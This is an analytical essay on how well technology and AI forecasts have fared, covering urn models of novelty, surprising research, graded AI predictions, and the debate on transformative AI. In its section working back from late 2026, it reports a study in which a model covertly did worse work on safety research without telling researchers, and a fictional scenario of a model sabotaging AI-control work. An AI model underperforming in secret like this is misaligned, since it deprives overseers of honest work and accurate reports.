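The philosophical difficulty is how anyone can give a probability to something they have never thought of. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1992) uses the example of a traveller who expects black crows and comes across a giant panda. The traveller could not have given pandas a probability beforehand, but could have had a view about how varied the local animals were. Zabell's solution, based on the mathematician John Kingman's work, is to give probabilities to patterns of repetition, such as two species seen once and one seen three times, without naming the species. This is consistent with the argument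 that nobody can predict new knowledge in detail, because the method estimates how often something new will turn up, not what it will be.

Zabell credits Alan Turing with noticing, during his wartime codebreaking, that the number of kinds seen once, twice and so on contains useful information. I. J. Good, who was Turing's statistical assistant, developed the idea after the war. Zabell's own subject is an older rule from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. It can be pictured as an urn containing a black ball and some coloured balls, one for each kind already known. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the black ball comes out, they put it back and add a ball of an entirely new colour. After *N* draws from an urn that began with *t* known colours, the chance of a new one is:

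1 / (*N* + *t* + 1)

With no known colours at the start, De Morgan's rule gives a chance of 1/201, or about 0.5%, after 200 draws. The Good–Turing rule gave 15% for the same number of observations because it uses the 30 species seen once, and De Morgan's rule doesn't. In a more general version, the black ball has weight θ and the chance is θ/(*N* + *t* + θ). To get 15% after 200 draws, θ has to be about 35.

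Zabell shows that these urn rules follow from a natural way of representing ignorance about which kinds exist, if the observations are exchangeable. Observations are exchangeable when their order doesn't affect their probability, so seeing a crow and then a panda is as likely as a panda and then a crow.

Exchangeability is a poor assumption for technology. Engineers could not have built the microprocessor before the transistor, so shuffling the history of computing gives impossible sequences. The rate of surprises may also change, as it did in physics after 1895. In De Morgan's urn, new colours become rarer with every draw. With θ at 35, the chance of drawing a new colour falls from 15% after 200 draws to 3% after 1,000. Inventions may behave differently, since each one gives engineers more parts to combine. Zabell mentions a rival model by the philosopher Theo Kuipers in which the rate of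 new kinds never falls to zero. We could not tell from a short history of technology which model is closer to the truth.

Deciding what counts as a kind is even harder. Biologists mostly agree on whether two birds belong to the same species, but there is no similar agreement on whether two inventions are of the same kind. If each of 200 inventions counts as its own kind, every kind has appeared once, and the rule gives a 100% chance that the next invention will be of a new kind. If a historian sorts them into ten large categories, such as medicine and transport, with several inventions in each, the chance is zero. Any figure in between would depend mainly on how the historian sorted them.

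The rule would work better on experts' suggestions. Suppose randomly chosen experts make 200 suggestions, 30 of which are each made by only one expert. The next suggestion from a similar expert would then have about a 15% chance of being new, so it would be worth asking more people. If only two of the 200 were unique, the researchers would have heard nearly everything such experts would suggest, but they still wouldn't know how much of the future such experts can imagine.

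### When improbable research matters most

Both methods treat every development alike, but leaving out an important one hurts a forecast more than leaving out a minor one. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) tested whether important research tends to look improbable beforehand. They used about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents.

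They described each paper by its subject keywords and, separately, by the journals it cited. Their model learned from earlier years where each keyword belonged among a set of research areas and how popular it was. It then predicted how often a combination *h* of keywords would appear in the following year:

λₕ = (Σ_d Π_i θ_id) × (Π_i r_i)

Here θ_id is the probability that keyword *i* belongs to research area *d*, and r_i is the keyword's popularity. The first bracket is large when all the keywords probably belong to the same area. Suppose there are two areas and one keyword has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Pairing it with a keyword that has 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while pairing it with one that has 0.1 and 0.9 gives only 0.18. If the two possible partners are equally popular, the expected number for the second pair is about a quarter of that for the first. A paper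 is more surprising when the expected number for its keywords is lower.

The model ranked a real combination of biomedical keywords above a random one about 98% of the time. The test is fairly easy, since most random combinations make no sense, but the result shows that researchers usually combine things that are already close together.

Shi and Evans then counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 10% most cited of its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising mix of journals were about four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were highly surprising in both ways were hits. The most surprising patents were about twice as likely as others to be hits.

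This suggests that a forecaster who lists only the most probable advances will miss a larger share of the important ones than of the rest. How much larger depends on how many papers are very surprising. If 10% of all papers are very surprising and half of those are hits, they account for half of all hits, and a forecaster who ignored them could not get coverage above 50%. If only 1% of papers are very surprising, they account for 5% of hits, and a forecaster who ignored them could still reach 95% coverage.

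Shi and Evans studied only published or patented work, and most strange combinations presumably failed before that stage or were never tried, so the finding doesn't show that improbable ideas are usually good. A forecaster could be right to doubt each strange combination and still miss the few that mattered. Citations also measure importance imperfectly. One paper on software for searching protein and DNA databases had ordinary biomedical keywords but an unusual mix of sources, and it became one of the most cited articles ever because so many scientists used the tool.

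Another limit of the model is that it can score only combinations of existing keywords, so it could not have measured how surprising X-rays were in 1895, when no keyword for them existed. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* describes a system for suggesting research topics that has a similar limit. The system used only concepts that had occurred at least nine times, and the paper includes a warning that such systems may miss promising concepts that are just beginning to emerge. Research of this kind therefore measures how surprising combinations of known concepts are, and probably understates how much of the most important work was unforeseen.

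Shi and Evans also looked at where the surprises came from. The distance between a paper's journal and its authors' usual fields was the best predictor of a hit, ahead of a mixed team or a varied career. Papers published furthest from their authors' usual fields were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. If outsiders produce so many of the surprises, a panel of a field's own experts is badly placed to foresee them. Gordon and Helmer let volunteers from other panels answer some questionnaires and later listed this as a weakness, because it diluted the experts' answers. That may be true when a panel is estimating the date of a known development. To test whether outsiders help a panel name new ones, researchers could run panels with and without them and see which named more of what later happened.

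## How forecasts of AI fared on numbers and on surprises

Recent AI forecasts avoid several problems that make the older record hard to use. Many forecasters gave probabilities, different groups answered the same questions, and the outcomes came within a few years. Most of these forecasts looked less than ten years ahead, so they are only indirect evidence about long-range forecasts, such as predictions for 2050. But AI changed so much in those years that the forecasts can still show whether people who get the numbers right also foresee strange developments.

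### Early predictions and the first benchmark contest

Stuart Armstrong, who had organised the grading of Kurzweil's forecasts, reviewed five famous AI predictions with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). One came from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers thought a small group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The reviewers concluded that experts were generally overconfident and poor at predicting when AI would arrive, and that explicit models did better than unaided judgement.

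In 2021 forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, offered prizes for predicting scores on four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was then about 7%, and the forecasters expected 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much, but a Google model scored 50% in 2022. On MMLU, a set of exams in many subjects, they expected the score to rise from 44% to 57% within a year, and it rose to 68%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that the forecasters had thought such high scores very unlikely, and that the experts he had talked to had also expected too little. Results fell short of the forecasts on only one of the four benchmarks, which measured how well vision systems resist deliberately misleading images.

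### A story about 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story that described each year from 2022 to 2026. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In 2025 a reader graded 35 statements about 2022 to 2024 from Kokotajlo's story on Arb's scales, in about an hour and mostly by intuition. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* rated 19 of them right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. Kokotajlo's hit rate fell from 78% for 2022 (7 of 9 statements) to 50% for 2023 (5 of 10) and 44% for 2024 (7 of 16).

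The grader was especially impressed by the prediction that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. As evidence, he first cited a model that had used about a fourteenth as many. A commenter then suggested a closer match, at 3 × 10²⁵. The grader also had the impression that Kokotajlo was more accurate about technical matters than about effects on society, and that he underestimated what AI could do.

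Collier (2026) went through the whole story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had correctly described how programs that predict text would become chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves before answering, and then groups of agents that check each other's work. He said he had simply asked what the obvious next step was at each stage, and had been lucky with the years. He also foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, but dated them two years too late.

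Developers mostly used coding, mathematics and web research to train language models as agents, whereas Kokotajlo had expected them to use games such as Diplomacy. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate systems for rival political groups. He thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he isn't sure, because the people who run bots don't publish their results.

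His oddest prediction was that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings, that users would find this unsatisfying, and that the companies would then try more interesting answers. Some companies have done so. But he did not foresee that people would post chatbots' strange remarks online, or that companies would train later models on those posts.

### AI 2027 and its pace

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), measured each quantity's pace, meaning how fast it was changing compared with the scenario. At a pace of 65%, changes that take a year in the scenario take about 18 months in reality.

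They put the overall pace at about 65%, and in July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so for the first figure they averaged within each subject before averaging across subjects. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75%.

The overall figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the recent rate of income, scaled up to a year) reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd reports that the scenario predicted $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

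The AI Futures Project judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. As predicted, coding agents began to change programmers' work, and general assistants that book trips or order food struggled to attract users. But some predictions were easy. The team admitted that a long passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. They had also imagined one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most about two months. The team graded its own work, and outside graders might be less generous about claims such as "struggle to get widespread usage".

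### Tournaments, surveys and panels

The best comparison of kinds of forecaster comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, Tetlock's name for the most accurate people in his earlier tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with the first 38 outcomes. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

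If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same advances in language models produced all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. In both fields the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may therefore have done better because they were optimistic about their field at a time when it advanced quickly. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a program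 that extended each trend, or even one that predicted no change, though predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

People who followed AI closely did better over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

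| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Extremely hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
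| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, though some were easier than the table suggests because, around the start of the survey, OpenAI announced a model that had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on the software test. The two largest errors were about the world outside the laboratory. Even these enthusiasts predicted only about half the actual revenue, and they greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology.

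A more senior panel made less accurate forecasts about the same mathematics test. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys more than 300 specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The actual score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks his forecast was too low partly because he assumed that the faster progress since 2024 might slow to its earlier rate.

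In spring 2026 the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a model had already reached 3.1 hours when the survey closed. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in early 2025 AI crossed a critical threshold for one danger in biology that most of the experts it surveyed had not expected it to cross before 2030.

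Forecasters who choose their own questions often choose new developments, and their results are more mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next year. It counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Its 48% hit rate for predictions one year ahead is close to the 45% that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener for predictions 33 years ahead. The two sets of predictions weren't equally difficult, so the comparison mainly shows that a short range doesn't guarantee a high score.

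### The forecast update of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project made its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. In November, all the update's forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all office work before 2028.

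Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), and estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. Progress 1.9 times as fast as before is 0.9 above the old rate, so the speed due to AI is about:

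1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure this high by November. The figure was also about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues then extended several recent trends, including programmers' reports of how much AI helps them and Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. Most of these trends pointed to the second half of 2027, and one to mid-2028.

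This evidence is uncertain in several ways. METR called the 80% share attributed to AI a guess. When it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of the total speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, the speed-up due to AI would be between about 1.1, which would be unremarkable, and 2.5. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this. The trends in the update are not independent, because they all cover the same year of fast progress.

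The group's dates have also moved both ways. They moved later during 2025, and in February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo still rated AI's contribution to AI research as behind the scenario. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's middle date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Other forecasters' dates moved the same way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that only one of the people it tracked moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to guess which way the next revision will go. When a group moves in the same direction for months, its members may be reacting too slowly or copying each other.

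### Working back from late 2026

To estimate coverage, we can take some major developments up to late 2026 and look for earlier forecasts of them.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar Millennium Prize. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

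People had imagined this years earlier. In August 2020 a user of the forecasting site Metaculus posted the question *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020), and in late 2025 the site's forecasters gave it a 38% chance. Most experts thought such a result was far away. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Even Todd, who expected more than most, had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

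The way the question was resolved justified some of the low probabilities. For the expert panel's question, a problem counted as solved only when the institute that awards the prizes agreed, and it waits at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the panel's question about 2027 should resolve as "no", and everyone who gave AI little chance should score well. The rule explains much less about 2030, for which the panel's median was about 20%. In Reynolds's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave only a 2% chance by 2027 but 40% by 2030. He went higher than the panel for 2030 mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. A different company solved one within a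 few months of the time Hassabis suggested.

The second development concerns how models behave. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matching tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. The model did not tell the researchers that it was doing worse work. *AI 2027* had described something very similar in the part of its story set in September 2027, where researchers find signs that a model is quietly sabotaging their work on controlling AI. The fictional model is protecting its own goals, though, while OpenAI linked GPT-6 Astra's behaviour to ethical doubts but could not find the exact cause.

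AI companions were less of a surprise. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that people would be starting relationships with automated personalities by 2019, which was a few years too early. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. Far fewer people use chatbots for company. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports a median expert forecast that 15% of American adults will use them for company daily by 2030. That is about 2.5 times the level when the experts answered, which implies about 6% in 2025.

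People also foresaw that AI would be very good at some things and poor at others that people find easy. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but only 86% when they had to be right every time, including on slightly altered versions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors.

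*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a critic of *AI 2027*, predicted that language models would keep making mistakes no five-year-old would make while the media praised their test scores. Models still make such mistakes, but the best ones now make few. The critic also predicted that AI would produce no important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027 except by accident, which has already proved wrong. One of *AI 2027*'s writers had read the forecast and agreed with that part.

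AI also became about as good at forecasting as the best people. It won the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting contest, for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of professionals beat a team of AI systems, but by a margin too small to be significant. In a podcast cited in Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to reach this level, and Tyler Cowen expected one or two. People who extended the trend in test scores had long expected it to happen in 2026 or 2027, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

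The table lists an early, clear forecast of each development. A wider search might find earlier ones.

| Development by late 2026 | Early clear forecast | Date or probability that forecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | isinlor, 2020 | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054. Expert panel in 2025: about 20% by 2030 |
| Groups of agents work on a problem together | Kokotajlo, 2021 | 2025, with no probability |
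| A model covertly does worse work on safety research | *AI 2027*, 2025 | September 2027 in the story, with no probability |
| People use AI as companions | Kurzweil, 1999 | Beginning by 2019. Tetlock and Karger: 15% of American adults daily by 2030 |
| Striking abilities beside failures at easy visual tasks | Moravec, 1988 | None |
| AI forecasts about as well as the best people | Trend extrapolators, cited by Alexander | 2026–2027. Silver: 10–15 years |
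| AI makes AI research about 1.7 times as fast | *AI 2027*, 2025 | About April 2027 in the story. Lifland and colleagues' model in August 2026: under 4% by November |

Someone had described each of the seven developments before it happened, so coverage is 100% on a lenient count. But the list is short and biased towards developments that already had names, so it leaves out others, such as the chatbot remarks that later models learned from.

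Even so, when experts put numbers on the most striking developments, they had usually heard of the idea but gave it too low a probability. This is closer to what Clarke called a failure of nerve than to what he called a failure of imagination. A reader in 2024 could have found forecasts of nearly everything in the table, but also of many things that never happened, and would have needed some way to tell them apart.

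### Jobs, profits and growth

On the economy, forecasters who expected little change did much better. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed predicted no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. In his 2021 story, Kokotajlo also wrote that AI would not yet be raising economic growth in 2026, which was nearly right. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, but called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

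Bolder predictions have mostly been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims and had settled five by September 2026. Only the forecast of the Olympiad gold medal was right. The other four wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. Because the site chooses the most prominent claims, its score of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

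In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push American unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Amodei's five-year deadline is more than three years away, but the change has hardly begun. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, fewer than one in 700 American jobs. Over the same period, work on data centres raised construction employment to 319,000 jobs above its trend.

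Companies that sell AI have earned more than almost anyone expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached $100 billion by July. Companies that buy AI have benefited less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Slow adoption doesn't explain this, since AI assisted about 5.7% of work by the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most of the panel had expected. To profit from AI, a firm often has to reorganise its work, and few forecasters had data on how long that takes.

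### Which way the errors lean

Since 2021 most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities and its makers' revenue, but they have more often overestimated its effects on politics, public opinion and office work. Wise found the same difference between inventions and their effects in American predictions from before 1940. There are exceptions in both directions, since progress on the software test was slower than forecasters expected and more people use chatbots than they expected.

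The direction of the error also depends on who is forecasting. Superforecasters and academic researchers usually predicted progress that was too slow, while predictions from AI company leaders and aggressive scenarios were usually somewhat too fast. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, also belongs to the second group. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as unsettled, and one, that freely downloadable models would fade away, as clearly wrong.

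None of this shows that forecasters will keep expecting too little. Most of the large surprises came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are very few independent tests. Someone looking only at 2025, when nearly every tracked forecaster was moving to later dates, might have concluded that forecasters tended to expect too much.

The 2022 tournament has 134 unresolved questions, many due to be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. We can't tell from the results so far whose longer-term forecasts to believe, because the most accurate participants held much the same range of views about the risk of human extinction by 2100 as the least accurate.

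## What the record implies for scenarios of transformative AI

People who agree about how past forecasts turned out can still draw opposite conclusions about transformative AI. Some expect AI to change the world beyond recognition and think most forecasts are too tame. Others expect large but gradual changes, because people and organisations take time to adapt. The two groups disagree mainly about whether earlier inventions are a fair comparison for AI.

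### The case for a future beyond recognition

The blog Second Thoughts usually argues that people overestimate what AI will do in the next few years. But its post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* argues that over several decades, AI could become the first technology that is more adaptable than people. When machines took over a job in the past, workers moved to other jobs that no machine could do. If AI learned those jobs before the workers could retrain, they would have no jobs to move to.

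The blogger accepts that regulation and politics would slow this down for a while, and tells a story about how AI might get round them. In 2055 a company or country lands 10,000 robots on Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, where there are no building permits to obtain and no workers worried about losing their jobs. The robots build copies of themselves, doubling their number every year to reach 10 million in 2065, then every six months to reach ten trillion in 2075. They also build computers that run ten trillion digital minds, which do about a million times as much research as humanity. The blogger says that what really happens will be "much more complicated and clever and stupid" than this story.

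The numbers in this story depend heavily on the doubling time. The robots double 30 times in 20 years. If each doubling took twice as long, they would double only 15 times, and there would be about 330 million robots in 2075 instead of ten trillion. Luu found the same weakness in the futurists' exponential curves. A reader of the essay also questioned its chart of world output, which rises ever more steeply over two thousand years. On a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line, the curve has been roughly straight since 1950. That growth is fast, but it doesn't suggest an imminent explosion.

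In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more broadly that the details of the long-term future are nearly impossible to predict, but that a radical transformation is easier to foresee. They expect AI to matter at least as much as the Industrial Revolution, because it could speed up invention and would probably have goals of its own. They think anyone who expects a normal future has to believe that machines will never become more intelligent than people.

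Yudkowsky and Soares write that the future will definitely get weird and that the only question is when. They are right that this is easier to claim than a detailed forecast, because a broad claim is always at least as likely as any detailed version of it. But it is also much harder to grade, and a government deciding what to do this year needs some idea of when the weirdness will arrive.

The most detailed argument comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They reason as follows:

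1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI models of a given ability become about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power for running them grows about 2.5 times. The number of AI researchers that companies could run therefore grows about 25 times a year.
3. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow far faster than it ever has.
4. A century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade. This figure allows for discoveries getting harder to make and for researchers duplicating each other's work.
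5. Slow experiments and scarce equipment might raise the requirement to 10,000 times.
6. Even if AI research effort grew only fivefold a year, it would grow about ten million times in a decade, which is far more than enough.

To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People still think and negotiate at their old speed, so they have only a tenth of the time to respond to events.

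### The case that institutions set the pace

The fifth step is where critics are most likely to object. If part of a job can't go any faster, speeding up the rest has a limited effect. Suppose a share *s* of the work has to run at the old speed, and AI makes everything else *k* times as fast. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Even if *k* is enormous, this can't exceed 1/*s*. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, which is possible only if less than a tenth of the work continues at the old speed. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, seven of them in clinical trials. If AI eliminated the other three years, development would be only 1.4 times as fast.

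MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and some kinds of biology could advance quickly even if medicine did not advance at all. AI could also design better experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. This is a reasonable defence of their claim about technology as a whole, but it means the century of progress might be very uneven. For instance, mathematics could advance by a hundred years' worth of progress while medicine advanced by only fifteen.

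Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also use medicine as their main example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They reject the choice that Yudkowsky and Soares offer because they think very capable machines can coexist with slow social change.

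Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They think anyone who points out that trials take years should then ask whether computer simulations or new regulatory procedures could make testing faster. The share of work still done at the old speed therefore depends partly on politics, and a forecaster who treats it as fixed may expect too little change.

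### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is a group of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the class of "normal" technologies and reject the idea that it is like a separate species. Their class includes electricity and the internet, so AI could belong to it and still have large effects. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi suggest a different class in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), from the same institute, and deny that AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They also complain that the debate about superintelligence grew out of science fiction from the 1990s.

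| AI compared with | What the comparison suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and the internet | Large effects that spread over decades | Neither could do research |
| The Industrial Revolution | A lasting jump in the rate of change | There has been only one |
| Bureaucracy and other social technologies | Changes in how people organise and share knowledge | It says little about what AI will be able to invent |
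| Ambitious technologies and unproved conjectures | A small chance of success in each period | The answer depends on how one counts attempts |

*Model Combination and Adjustment* describes the resulting argument as "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that its class is the right one. A reference class is most reliable when it has many members and the new case resembles them about as closely as they resemble each other. No class for AI meets both conditions. The class of earlier inventions has hundreds of members, but none of them could invent things themselves, as transformative AI could. The Industrial Revolution may be a closer match, but it is only one case, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

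The last row of the table shows how much a small choice can matter. Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* describes estimates that start from how often people have achieved other ambitious goals, then adjust for the number of researchers and the money spent on computing. Suppose the class suggests a 1 in *N* chance of success at the first attempt. A common rule, which lowers the chance a little after every failure, says that after *n* failures the chance of success within the next *m* attempts is:

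*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Suppose the goal is a machine that can do all intellectual work, and each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as one failed attempt, so *n* is 70. The chance of success in the next ten years is then about 3% if *N* is 300 and about 8% if *N* is 50. An attempt could instead mean a fixed amount of research effort, scaled so that the past still counts as 70 attempts. If the next decade brings ten times as much effort as all the years before it, *m* is 700, and the chance is about 65% even if *N* is 300. In these calculations, which all use the same history, changing what counts as an attempt affects the result far more than changing the class.

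Some evidence favours treating AI as one more technology. World output has grown fairly steadily since 1950, even though jet aircraft, nuclear power, computers and the internet all arrived in that time and changed people's lives. By late 2026 AI had not clearly raised productivity. But if AI is only now beginning to do research, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires, its effect on growth would still be small.

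AI has started producing new knowledge, which is evidence that it is a source of new technology. It has solved famous open problems in mathematics and, by METR's estimates, is already speeding up AI research. But Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks whose answers are easy to check and its results on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

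The successes in mathematics don't settle the dispute, because both sides expected something like them. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted that progress would speed up most in mathematics and computer science and least where experiments are slow. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to do well on tasks such as writing proofs that a computer can check. The slow fields would provide better evidence. If the time between an AI discovery and its wide use in hospitals or factories falls sharply, institutions are a weaker limit than Kapoor and colleagues think. If AI keeps solving hard problems for another five years and that delay hardly changes, MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario will look much less likely outside mathematics and software.

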